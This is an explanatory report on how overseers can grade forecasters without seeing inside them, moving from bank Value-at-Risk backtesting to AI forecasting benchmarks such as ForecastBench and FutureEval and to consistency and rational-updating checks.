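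A supervisor could also test for excessive caution. A correct model has an 8% chance of producing no exceedances in 250 days, so one clean year is weak evidence of overstated risk, but the chance falls to 0.7% over 500 days. The overstatement at the US banks varied, so a supervisor could not correct it simply by scaling the figures down. Almost all the exceedances that Berkowitz and O'Brien found fell between August and October 1998, after Russia defaulted on its debt, and at two banks the average loss beyond VaR was about as large as VaR itself.

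### The crisis of 2007–09

The same pattern returned on a larger scale. *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) covers five large US banks from the early 2000s through the financial crisis. Before June 2007, the banks' VaR was roughly twice the loss that they exceeded on 1% of days, and their losses almost never exceeded VaR. During the crisis, losses exceeded VaR on 2.7% to 4% of days at three banks, and on 5% and 10% of days at the other two.

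Over the whole period, four of the five banks passed a test of the number of exceedances, because the few in calm years offset the many during the crisis. All five failed the test of whether exceedances occurred independently of one another. The Basel rule's one-year window prevents past caution from hiding new failures, since a 10% exceedance rate would produce about 25 exceedances in 250 days. But the short window also makes the count a weak test for smaller faults.

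The banks' models adapted too slowly. They estimated risk from one to five years of market history, and banks added new data with an average delay of about a month. Both US studies compared the banks' models with a simple GARCH model fitted to each bank's past profits and losses, with no information about its positions. A GARCH model raises its risk estimate after large gains or losses. In the 1998 turmoil, the GARCH model's VaR rose by 80% to 250% at four of the five banks with exceedances, while the banks' own VaR changed by between −20% and +30%. In the 2007–09 crisis, the GARCH model still had too many exceedances, but it had fewer than the banks' models and they did not cluster.

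A supervisor can run such a benchmark without understanding the portfolio, but it doesn't fully replace the banks' models. O'Brien and Szerszen found that the banks' figures were better than the benchmark's at predicting which days would bring large gains or losses, even though their general level was wrong. The banks' models therefore contained useful information that a better correction could have used.

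Some banks may also have understated their risk deliberately. *The strategic under-reporting of bank risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) examines 497 quarterly records from large US, European and Canadian banks. The banks averaged 0.54 exceedances a quarter, close to the 0.63 that a correct model would produce, but the average was 0.09 in 2002–06, 1.52 in 2007–09 and 0.15 in 2010–13. When a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceedances in the next quarter. Banks with little equity have the most to gain from reporting a low VaR, because raising new capital is expensive for them.

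Banks just inside the yellow zone had almost five times as many exceedances in the following quarter as banks just inside the green zone. This could be because a fifth exceedance raises a bank's multiple by 0.40 and a sixth by only another 0.10, so a bank already in the yellow zone loses less from another one.

Another, innocent explanation is that a bank that has just lost money or had several exceedances may hold positions that are still volatile. *Evaluating Banks' Value-at-Risk Models during the COVID-19 Crisis* (2023) found that exceedances in the previous ten business days predicted further exceedances. Begley and colleagues controlled for market-wide shocks and, in further tests, for earlier exceedances, which makes deliberate under-reporting a more likely explanation but doesn't prove it.

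### March 2020

Regulators relaxed the automatic penalties during the pandemic. Abboud, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash*, counted 57 exceedances at nine of the largest US banks in the first quarter of 2020. Correct models would have produced about six. The penalties would have raised capital requirements across US banks by $3.3 billion, but their regulators first froze the multiples and then excluded every exceedance from 6 to 27 March. The UK regulator also let banks offset the increase in their capital requirements, according to the Bank of England's *Statement on VAR back-testing exceptions temporary approach* (2020).

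Abboud and colleagues tested whether the models were at fault by running several benchmarks on a simple portfolio of shares, government bonds and corporate bonds. The best benchmark, a GARCH model with daily updates, had six exceedances in the quarter, while the real banks averaged 6.3 on far more complicated portfolios. Benchmarks that used the past distribution of returns had nine, and a GARCH model with week-old data and parameters from 2019 had eleven.

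This comparison is a good reason not to blame the banks' modellers, although their usual caution should have given them an advantage. Their figures still couldn't be trusted, because losses exceeded VaR on about 10% of days, which means VaR was far too low, whoever calculated it. The automatic increase both punishes bad modelling and corrects figures that are too low, and in March 2020 only the correction was justified. Regulators gave up both the penalty and the correction because forcing banks to find more capital during the crash could have made it worse.

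### Expected shortfall and the rules in 2026

VaR doesn't measure how far a loss goes past the threshold. Suppose two portfolios each have a VaR of $10 million, but on days when losses exceed that, one loses $11 million and the other $100 million. Their exceedance counts are the same. Regulators are therefore moving to expected shortfall, the average loss on those days, which is $11 million for the first portfolio and $100 million for the second.

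Expected shortfall is harder to grade. If a VaR model is correct, the chance of an exceedance is 1% for any portfolio, so a supervisor can calculate the pass mark without knowing the bank's positions. The distribution of losses beyond VaR depends on the portfolio. There are also very few such losses, so one can change the average considerably. If a bank's three worst losses in a year are $11 million, $12 million and $40 million, their average is $21 million, but without the largest it is $11.5 million. O'Brien and Szerszen note that expected shortfall needs a larger sample than VaR for the same accuracy. Their own estimates were reasonably close before the 2007–09 crisis but too low during it.

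Under the new international standards, expected shortfall sets the capital requirement, but supervisors still grade models by counting VaR exceedances. A model can therefore pass even if its expected shortfall estimate is wrong. The Basel Committee also requires each trading desk to pass desk-level tests every quarter to use a model. One of these, the profit-and-loss attribution test, checks whether the risk model reproduces the desk's daily gains and losses. It uses information from every day, not just the worst 1%.

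Adoption has been slow. A US proposal in March would replace VaR with expected shortfall (Federal Reserve, 2026) and move from firm-wide models to models for individual desks (Simpson Thacher, *Basel III Endgame Evolution*, 2026). In April the UK was still reviewing the US and EU plans before settling its own rules (Devasabai, *BoE's Bailey expects global consensus on FRTB internal models*, 2026). EU banks remain on the older framework throughout 2026. In June the European Commission adopted measures that would soften the new rules for three years from 1 January 2027, unless the European Parliament or the Council objects (*Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules*).

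Banks can also avoid the tests by giving up their models and using a standard formula. Bank of Montreal and UBS, which are already under the new rules, both did so, according to *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* (Wood, 2026). *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say* (Wilkes, 2026) reports that risk managers expect even a softer, US-inspired version of the rules to bring back only a few models. If a test makes a model too expensive to use, the supervisor loses any information the model captured that the formula leaves out.

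### What would carry over to an AI predictor

Suppose that each day an AI system forecasts a level of electricity demand that a region should exceed on only 1% of days. A grid operator could apply the Basel count without understanding the system. The operator could agree in advance how large a safety margin to add after five or ten exceedances, and require the developer to explain each one. It could also run a simple benchmark on past demand, test whether exceedances cluster, and treat two years without an exceedance as a fault.

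These methods need frequent outcomes. If the system made one forecast a quarter, collecting 1,600 outcomes would take 400 years. Grading forecasts for many regions at once would help only if their errors were largely independent. The 57 exceedances of early 2020 mostly came from a single market crash, so they were much weaker evidence than 57 separate failures. The operator could also grade a less extreme forecast, such as the level that demand should exceed on 5% of days, but would then have to assume that the system's skill extends to rarer events.

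Frequent updates are another difficulty, because a developer that replaces its model every few months never builds up a six-year record for any version. A bank can test a new model on old market data, but an AI system tested on past events may have already learned the outcomes in training.

An overseer also needs an acceptable alternative to the predictor, or its threat to stop using the predictor isn't credible. Banks can fall back on the standard formula. The grid operator would probably keep using the AI system even in the red zone if its only alternative were a much worse forecast, and the developer would know that.

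## AI forecasters of world events: outcomes that arrive months later

A bank learns every evening whether it lost more than its VaR, but someone assessing how well an AI system forecasts elections, wars or interest rates may wait months for each outcome. By then, the developer has often replaced the system. Two public tests grade such systems despite the delay, by having language models answer questions about events that haven't happened yet. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, and the forecasting website Metaculus runs FutureEval.

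### Why past events make a poor test

Testing a model on past events is quicker than waiting for new outcomes, but the answers can leak to the model. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this happens. In parametric leakage, the model learned the outcome during training. In feature leakage, information from after the forecast date gets into the model's inputs, for example through a web search.

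Both are hard to prevent. Developers state a knowledge cutoff, the date at which a model's training data ends, but *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) warns that these dates can be wrong and that later stages of training may add newer information. Telling a model to ignore what it learned in training doesn't reliably work, and search engines' date filters can return pages that contain later information.

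In *OracleProto*, Ma, Ruan and colleagues (2026) built a backtest with several defences against leaks. It includes only questions dated after the model's stated cutoff, restricts searches to earlier pages, and uses a separate AI detector to remove any result that reveals later events. An audit found that 1.37% of the search results still leaked. A model could read up to 20 results per question, and if leaks were independent, a model that read all 20 would have a 24% chance of seeing at least one. The real chance is probably lower, because leaks are likely to cluster on a few questions. A leaked page also doesn't always contain the answer.

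Small leaks matter because good forecasters differ by small margins. If the answers to one question in ten leak to a model, its Brier score will be about 10% lower even though it is no better at forecasting.

A prospective test uses questions about events that haven't happened yet, so the answers can't leak. But it can take months or longer, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes. Researchers also can't repeat it under the same conditions, so a higher score in a later test may only reflect easier questions.

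### How the two tests work

ForecastBench regularly releases a set of 500 questions. Half are dataset questions, which software generates from public data series. An example is whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a given date. For each dataset question, forecasters give probabilities for up to eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead. The other half are market questions, which come from forecasting sites and prediction markets. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price is roughly the probability that traders assign to the event. The human benchmark comes from 39 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, who answered one set of questions in July 2024.

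FutureEval is a series of contests, the most recent of which lasted about four months each. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast 297 questions. Metaculus opened a new question every two hours and closed it 90 minutes later. Ten professional forecasters answered a random third of the questions. They had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots.

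It then compared the professionals' combined forecast with that of the ten best bots, which it chose by their results on the other two-thirds of the questions. If it had chosen them on the shared questions, it would have selected partly for luck, and the bot team would have looked better than it was. For a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is

100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / professionals' probability for it)

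Suppose the bots give an event a 60% chance and the professionals give it 66%. If the event happens, the bots lose 9.5 points, which is 100 times the difference between the two teams' logarithmic scores.

### The standing in December 2026

In the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus found the professionals 20 points ahead per question. On 1 December 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported a lead of 0.26 points.

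| Contest | Bots' score against professionals | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | about −7 to 6 |

A deficit of 20 points means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, while a deficit of 0.26 points means they gave it 0.3% less.

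The last interval is an estimate from Wilson's p-value of 0.935. If the two teams were equally good, luck would produce a gap at least this large 93.5% of the time. But the contest was too small to rule out a lead of several points for either side, so the result doesn't show that they are equally good. If the professionals really are 1.25 points better, which was their lead in spring, Metaculus would need about 2,300 questions to detect it. This assumes the variation between questions seen that season and a 5% chance each of a false positive and a false negative. At 99 questions a contest and three contests a year, that would take almost eight years.

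The professionals did somewhat better when ranked as individuals. In summer they took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring. Adding more bots didn't help; a team of all 274 scored −12.

On ForecastBench, several systems had become "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters by July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The p-value was 0.41 for the leading system, from Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. When fewer questions have resolved, a system is more likely to get this label despite a real gap. The Institute says its results fit parity better than an AI lead. It planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but had not published results from it by early December.

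Alexander (2026) goes further in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writing in November that AI forecasters "equal or beat" top people on traditional questions. FutureEval's summer result is consistent with "equal" but provides no evidence for "beat". De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that in August bots held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, where they compete with people. These claims mostly concern specialised systems that combine models with search and other tools. Alexander puts general-purpose models about six months behind them.

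### Comparing forecasts made two years apart

ForecastBench compares current AI systems with people who answered different questions in 2024, so it has to adjust scores for question difficulty. For market questions, it takes the forecast's squared error and subtracts the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due. A negative score means the forecaster did better than the market. The superforecasters' Brier score on their resolved market questions was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173.

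For dataset questions, which have no market price, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* describes a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty and each forecaster's skill together, using forecasters who answered some of the same questions. Suppose the superforecasters averaged 0.12 on the 2024 questions and a new AI model averages 0.15 on the 2026 questions, where lower scores are better. If an older model averaged 0.16 on the 2024 questions and 0.21 on the 2026 questions, the newer questions appear to be harder by 0.05. Subtracting this from the new model's 0.15 gives a comparable score of 0.10, which is better than the superforecasters' 0.12.

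But the older model may have done worse in 2026 partly because its knowledge was out of date. If the questions were only 0.02 harder, the new model's comparable score is 0.13, and the superforecasters are still ahead. ForecastBench reduces this problem by dropping models from the difficulty estimate once they are more than a year past their knowledge cutoff. No single model then covers both 2024 and 2026, so the comparison runs through a chain of models, and each link adds error. The Institute acknowledges that the extrapolation becomes less reliable over time.

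The published scores can also mislead. Since March 2026 the leaderboard has used the Brier Index, which is (1 − √Brier score) × 100. Always forecasting 50% scores 50, and perfect forecasts score 100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (2026) first described the index as strictly proper, then corrected this, because on a single question the index depends on the absolute error, which rewards exaggeration. Over hundreds of questions, that incentive is negligible.

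A larger problem is that the index isn't comparable across dates. To turn an adjusted score into an index, ForecastBench first adds back the market's average Brier score on all resolved questions. The pseudonymous Dominus (2026) calculates in a reanalysis, *The Copier Line*, that this average rose by 37% between April and August 2026. The superforecasters' index on market questions therefore fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although neither their forecasts nor their adjusted score had changed.

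In April, the best AI's error on market questions was about 50% larger than the superforecasters' (0.059 versus 0.039). In August, the same gap of 0.02 would have made the AI's error only a third larger. An overseer tracking progress should therefore use the adjusted scores.

### Which questions resolve first

Of the 90 market questions that the superforecasters answered in July 2024, only 57 had resolved two years later, and those 57 are not a fair sample of the full set. Suppose someone writes 100 questions about whether various events will happen before 2030, each with a true chance of 30%. During the first year, a question can resolve "yes" if the event happens, but it usually can't resolve "no" until 2030. On the questions that resolve "yes" early, a forecaster who said 60% gets a better Brier score (0.16) than one who correctly said 30% (0.49). Scoring only the resolved questions therefore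 recreates the forecaster's dilemma, because the cases are selected by when they resolve.

Dataset questions don't have this bias, because all questions with the same date resolve together. In their original design, Karger and colleagues graded forecasts on unresolved market questions against the latest crowd forecast. This removes most of the bias but rewards agreement with the crowd, even where the crowd is wrong.

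By the time slow questions resolve, the systems that answered them are obsolete. ForecastBench ranks a new system on its main leaderboard after 50 days, when about 70% of the systems in the top quarter can be expected to stay there. In FutureEval, outside developers may change their bots during a contest, so a bot's score reflects its developer's work over a season rather than any one version. Metaculus keeps its own bots fixed, which makes them better for comparing models. An overseer who needs an answer sooner can check whether a system's forecasts contradict one another, but consistent forecasts can still be wrong.

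### Good Judgment's objections

The sharpest criticism of ForecastBench comes from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions to governments and businesses. It would lose business if clients believed AI predictions were as good.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, published in July 2026, objects that the superforecasters in 2024 hardly updated their forecasts and worked largely alone, although research shows that teams do better. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, from April, adds that about eight people answered each question, half the minimum in a typical paid project. AI developers can also study the format and data sources of the dataset questions, which were new to the superforecasters.

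These are good reasons to doubt that ForecastBench measured people at their best. But FutureEval has a new human benchmark each season, and its professionals can discuss the questions. Their lead still shrank from 20 points to almost nothing. FutureEval doesn't test Good Judgment's claim about updating, since the professionals have only three days for each question. Good Judgment also cited a statement that Metaculus's professionals had led every contest "by a large margin", which no longer fits the 2026 results.

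In April the company pointed out that four Google DeepMind models had ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard in March, but only one still did a few weeks later. It was right to call such an early lead noise, but 17 systems ranked above the superforecasters on the same leaderboard by July. That leaderboard covers only dataset questions.

Good Judgment's evidence that superforecasters are still ahead is thin. It says that AI has not matched them in its client work, but calls this a small sample. It also cites a Financial Times backtest in which an AI system did no better than the market at predicting US interest-rate decisions, and says that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these. The test began with November 2024, and the Federal Reserve normally decides eight times a year, so the test covered little more than a dozen decisions. In September 2025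 the superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100% when the market was in the low 90s, and the cut came. Stating 100% instead of 92% improved their Brier score on that question by 0.006, but their penalty under logarithmic scoring would have been infinite if there had been no cut.

Its more serious objection is to the questions. Decision-makers often need forecasts about situations with little data, while many of ForecastBench's market questions, such as whether July 2026 will be the warmest July ever, can be answered largely from records. Decision-makers also ask conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a market crash. Alexander reports that about a year earlier the Institute found AI systems much worse at these conditional questions, and that in November 2026 experts still thought the systems weaker than top superforecasters.

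A forecaster with a good average score can also be consistently wrong in one field. Alexander notes that human and AI forecasters alike have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of mathematics' Millennium Problems that year, and AI solved one in September. One such miss proves little, since 5% events do happen, but repeated misses in the same direction are a calibration failure. Neither test shows how well these systems would forecast a catastrophe that has never happened.

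### The market price as a baseline

On market questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due, so a system can get a decent score by copying that price. The correlation between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the prices in its prompt was 0.994, and 26 of its 122 forecasts matched the price exactly.

Dominus calculated that a forecaster who copied every market price unchanged would have had a Brier Index of 70.9 in August 2026. Three-quarters of the 273 leaderboard entries scored no better than this, though the superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi scored 76.6.

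ForecastBench also runs its own basic models with and without the price. Their median score was 51.5 without it, barely better than always saying 50%, and 68.1 with it. Nearly all of their apparent skill with the price therefore came from the price itself, and they would have scored higher by submitting it unchanged.

The system should be compared with the best forecast that the overseer could get without it. If an active market covers the question, that forecast is the market price, and a system scoring 68 makes the overseer worse off. But most questions that a government or company might ask have no market. For those, the baseline is a human forecaster or a long-run average, and a score obtained with the price in the prompt is weak evidence of how well the system would do. No one has published a comparison of the leading outside systems with and without the price. FutureEval comes closer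 to testing systems without it, because bots can't see the professionals' forecasts, although they can search the web for prices on similar questions.

The baseline must also use information from the right time. The hurricane centre runs its baseline model only on what forecasters knew when they made their forecasts. ForecastBench instead scores market questions against the price on the due date, because systems with web access can look up current prices. That price is harder to beat than the one in the prompt. On the same questions, the due-date price has a Brier score of 0.0767 and the prompt price has 0.0843, where lower is better.

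### Testing 527 forecasters at once

Dominus then tested whether each of 527 entries had done better or worse than the market. To estimate how much an entry's average adjusted score could vary by luck, Dominus drew 2,000 random samples, with repeats, from the entry's resolved questions and recalculated the average for each sample. After correction for the number of tests, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

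Dominus describes this as a comparison with the price forecasters were shown, but the adjusted scores subtract the later, more accurate price. An entry that copied the price in its prompt would therefore score about 0.008 worse than the baseline, a gap that could count as a significant loss over thousands of questions. Some of the 442 may have done no worse than the price they saw.

The correction is necessary because some forecasters will beat any baseline by luck. If all 527 were exactly as good as the market, about 13 would appear significantly better at the usual 2.5% threshold. Most are clearly worse, so Dominus estimates that only about 90 could plausibly be as good as the market. Luck alone would make about two of those 90 appear significantly better, and two forecasters did: Cassi (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017).

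The correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5%. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is below 0.05 × rank/527. That entry and all those before it count as discoveries. To pass alone, the best entry would need a p-value below 0.0001, and Cassi's was about 40 times that. No entry could have passed alone, because the smallest p-value that 2,000 samples could produce was 0.0005.

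Someone who chooses a forecaster to test before seeing the results doesn't need to correct for the other 526. Dominus argues that this applies to Cassi and the superforecasters because others had named them three weeks earlier. The argument is fair for the superforecasters, who were the human benchmark from the start, but weaker for Cassi, which the Institute singled out because it already led the leaderboard, largely on the same questions. A clean test of Cassi would use only questions that resolved after the Institute named it.

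The best estimate is that Cassi and the superforecasters are both better than the market by about 0.02, although no forecaster demonstrably beat it. A much larger lead would be hard to achieve, because half the market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, where there is little room to improve on the price.

### Is there a ceiling near the human level?

If AI forecasters have caught up with the best people, they may soon overtake them, or they may have little room left to improve. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They think most of the remaining error is due to chance and people are already close to the limit of accuracy.

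In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Scott Alexander argues that the best forecasts can still improve. He was replying to Daniel Reeves, who co-authored a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on American football and 6% on film revenues. Alexander answers that sports leagues deliberately keep matches unpredictable. Well-informed forecasts of those matches had a Brier score about 0.04 better than always saying 50%, while Metaculus's professionals beat the same baseline by 0.13 on world events. World events are therefore more predictable than football, but this doesn't show how much anyone could improve on the professionals' forecasts.

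Alexander thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond top human forecasters. He estimates how good it could get by analogy with past advances, including chess computers. If a market dominated by strong forecasters put an event at 50% and it then happened, he estimates that the best possible AI would on average have given it between 54% and 62%. He admits these are rough guesses, and the chess analogy behind the highest one is weak because chess involves no chance.

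Even the lowest figure would be a useful improvement. A calibrated system could assign an average probability of 54% to events that happen by forecasting 64% on half the questions and 36% on the others. Its Brier score would be 0.23, compared with the market's 0.25. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 500 independent questions, which is feasible.

Brier scores can disprove a claimed limit on forecasting accuracy, but they can't confirm one, because nobody observes q, the true chance of an event. Without q, we can't tell how much of a score is due to chance. If a system scores 0.10 over thousands of questions, the part due to chance can't be much more than 0.10, but it could be far less. If scores stop improving, the forecasters may have reached the limit, or they may all lack the same knowledge.

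Disagreement between forecasters gives a limit from the other side. If one says 40% and another says 60%, they can't both be right about the same chance, and at least one must be 10 points or more away from it. For two forecasts p and r and an outcome y,

((p + r)/2 − y)² = ½(p − y)² + ½(r − y)² − ¼(p − r)²

If two equally accurate forecasters typically differ by 20 points, averaging their forecasts lowers the Brier score by 0.01, so neither has reached the limit of accuracy. Metaculus found in spring 2026 that a team of the two best bots did better than the best bot alone, so individual bots still had room to improve. The same calculation on the bot team's and the professional team's forecasts would give a minimum for how much better than both a forecaster could do.

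Measuring q directly would require replaying history. The Institute is doing something like this with Freeciv, a strategy game, to study whether AI systems can predict the effects of actions. Researchers can reload a saved game, run it many times and count how often an event happens. They could then separate a forecaster's error from chance, but only for the game. World politics may be more or less predictable.

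## Tests that need no outcome: consistency checks and peer prediction

An overseer can test a forecast for 2040 today by checking whether it contradicts the predictor's other forecasts, whether the predictor revises it sensibly, and how it compares with other forecasters' predictions.

### Betting against a contradiction

Suppose a predictor gives event A a 60% chance and event B a 50% chance if A happens. The chance of both must then be 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%. If the predictor puts that chance at 20%, at least one of the three forecasts must be wrong, whatever happens later.

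Anyone who could bet at those odds would make a certain profit. Each full bet below pays 100 cents if it wins, and the bet on "B if A" is refunded if A doesn't happen. The table shows the bettor's gain or loss in cents:

| Bet | A and B | A but not B | Not A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy "A and B" at 20 | +80 | −20 | −20 |
| Sell "B if A" at 50 | −50 | +50 | 0 |
| Sell half a bet on A at 60 | −20 | −20 | +30 |
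| Total | +10 | +10 | +10 |

The contradiction doesn't show which forecast is wrong. But at least one of the three must be about 5 percentage points or more from the true chance, because changing each by less couldn't make them consistent.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use the bettor's guaranteed profit to measure how serious a contradiction is. At fixed odds a bettor could repeat the trick without limit, so they assume a market in which the odds shift as the bettor trades and payments follow the logarithmic score. If a is the forecast for A, b the forecast for B given A, and c the forecast for both, the largest guaranteed profit is

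V = −2 ln(√(abc) + √((1 − ab)(1 − c)))

In the example this is 0.013, and the bettor would move the three forecasts to 57%, 43% and 25%, which are consistent. Paleka and colleagues count 0.01 or more as a failure. A bettor can make roughly 0.01 when a forecaster gives an event 50% and its opposite 60%. The measure is stricter near 0 and 100%. If a forecaster gives an event 89% and its opposite 1%, the total is also 10 points away from 100%, but the profit is more than five times as large.

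### Chess, forecasts and bail

The idea of testing AI this way goes back to *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023). It starts with chess, where programs already play far better than the people checking them. Leela Chess Zero rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). If a position has no pawns and no castling, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change who should win. Yet in 200,000 such positions, Leela's ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.05 in 20% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%.

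A search that evolved positions to make the contradictions larger found up to nine times as many severe ones as random sampling did. Giving Leela eight times as much computation per position reduced the failures by a factor of three to seven but didn't eliminate them. Leela therefore still made rare blunders that a novice could recognise, despite its excellent average record.

The researchers also tested forecasts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both since superseded. GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, but the total was off by more than 20 points in 11% of cases. Rewording a question moved GPT-4's forecast by more than 20 points in 12.5% of cases. It also failed 59% of the tests of Bayes' rule, which links the chance of A given B to the chance of B given A. That failure rate looks worse than it is, because the researchers took the square root of the gap between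 the two sides of the rule before applying the 20-point cut-off, so a gap of just over 4 points counted as a failure.

In the legal tests, GPT-3.5 decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases it refused bail but would have granted it if the suspect's criminal record had been worse. A consistency check can find such errors even though nobody learns whether a jailed suspect would have reoffended if released.

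### Does consistency track accuracy?

A contradiction proves that something is wrong, but an overseer also wants to know whether forecasters with fewer contradictions are more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested eight language models, with and without step-by-step reasoning, on ten kinds of check. The questions concerned events in mid-2024, after the models' training data ended. The researchers then correlated each forecaster's average violation with its Brier score:

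| Measure | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions written from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional check (A, B given A, both) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same check with three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Negation (an event and its opposite) | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Errors on a general knowledge exam | 0.55 | 0.38 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that contradictions ranked the forecasters perfectly. All ten checks together ranked them only slightly better than the exam did. Much of the correlation may therefore arise because more capable models do better at everything. The two conditional checks ranked the forecasters much better. With ten checks and so few forecasters, one check could score highest by luck, but both conditional checks did well on both sets of questions.

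These correlations compare forecasters with one another. They don't show that a particular forecast is more likely to be wrong because it contradicts another, so an overseer can't use them to decide which of a predictor's forecasts to distrust.

Paleka and colleagues have also published 3,000 consistency checks on questions that resolve by 2028, which an overseer can use to compare forecasters now. Such a comparison assumes that the relationship between consistency and accuracy, found among 2024 models on questions a few months ahead, also holds for much better forecasters and for questions years ahead.

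Simple consistency checks may already be less useful for telling strong models apart. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models handled mutually exclusive and nested events consistently. But *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.1 with web search still gave contradictory forecasts on questions based on ForecastBench when it forecast each one separately. A model that sees related questions together can easily make its answers consistent, so an overseer should ask them in separate sessions.

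### Consistent but wrong

A forecaster who treats every event as an independent coin toss gives A a 50% chance, B a 50% chance if A happens, and both together a 25% chance. These forecasts pass the conditional check but reflect no knowledge of the events. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes the negation and rewording checks but fails the conditional one.

Removing contradictions can even make the forecast we care about less accurate. Suppose an event and its opposite each have a true chance of 50%, and a forecaster gives them 50% and 60%. The nearest consistent pair is 45% and 55%. Switching to that pair cuts the total squared error from 0.01 to 0.005, but the forecast for the event, which was exactly right, is now 5 percentage points too low.

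Early attempts to make forecasts more consistent, by adjusting them afterwards or by changing the prompt, didn't generalise. Paleka and colleagues replaced a model's forecasts with the consistent ones that a bettor would have moved them to. This reduced the kind of contradiction they corrected, but didn't reliably reduce other kinds or improve accuracy. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question alongside its opposite, its negation failures fell from 11% to 3%, but its rewording failures rose from 12.5% to 17%.

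Yuan and colleagues have improved both consistency and accuracy. For each question, they generated related ones and had GPT-5.1 forecast them all. They then trained a smaller model to read each group's forecasts and reasoning and produce new forecasts. The training penalised Brier error, contradictions and large departures from the original forecasts. On questions released from May to July 2026, contradictions fell by 82–90% and the Brier score improved by 9%, from 0.152 to 0.138.

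Much of that gain came from making more forecasts, since averaging ten runs of GPT-5.1 on the same question improved the Brier score by 7%. An untrained language model removed every contradiction but made the Brier score 4% worse. Without the written reasoning, the trained model's gain fell from 9% to 3%. But that reasoning doesn't show how the forecaster reached its answer, and Xu and colleagues warn that a forecasting agent's reasoning can be coherent and still not support its conclusion.

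The work shows that consistency and accuracy can improve together, but the gain in accuracy was visible only when forecasts were compared with outcomes. Yuan and colleagues measured consistency on the same three kinds of relation they used in training, so their model's low rate of contradictions is weak evidence that it understands the world better. An overseer should keep some kinds of consistency check out of training, perhaps the conditional ones, which tracked accuracy best in 2024.

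### Revisions over time

An overseer can also learn from how a forecast changes. A rational forecaster shouldn't be able to predict its own revisions, so its next forecast should, on average, equal its current one. Mathematicians call this the martingale property.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, derive a simple test from this. They measure movement as the squared change in the forecast, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0 or 100%. If a forecast moves from p to r, then

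movement − fall in uncertainty = (r − p)² − [p(1 − p) − r(1 − r)] = (2p − 1)(p − r)

For a rational forecaster, p − r is zero on average, so the whole expression is too. Over any period, the expected sum of squared changes equals the expected fall in p(1 − p), so a forecaster that keeps revising its forecasts should, on average, be getting closer to certainty.

Suppose a forecast swings between 50% and 70% and back. Each change adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the movement. Uncertainty falls from 0.25 to 0.21 on the way up and returns to 0.25 on the way down. After ten round trips, total movement is 0.8 and uncertainty is still 0.25. A rational forecaster who starts at 50% should average 0.25 of movement over the life of the question, up to and including the outcome.

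One such record could still be bad luck. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a rational forecaster starting at 50% has at most a 5% chance of total movement above about 2.07, which takes 26 of these round trips. Their simulations suggest that the true 5% threshold is nearer 1.31, or 17 round trips. With many questions, the overseer can detect smaller faults by averaging the difference between movement and the fall in uncertainty across them.

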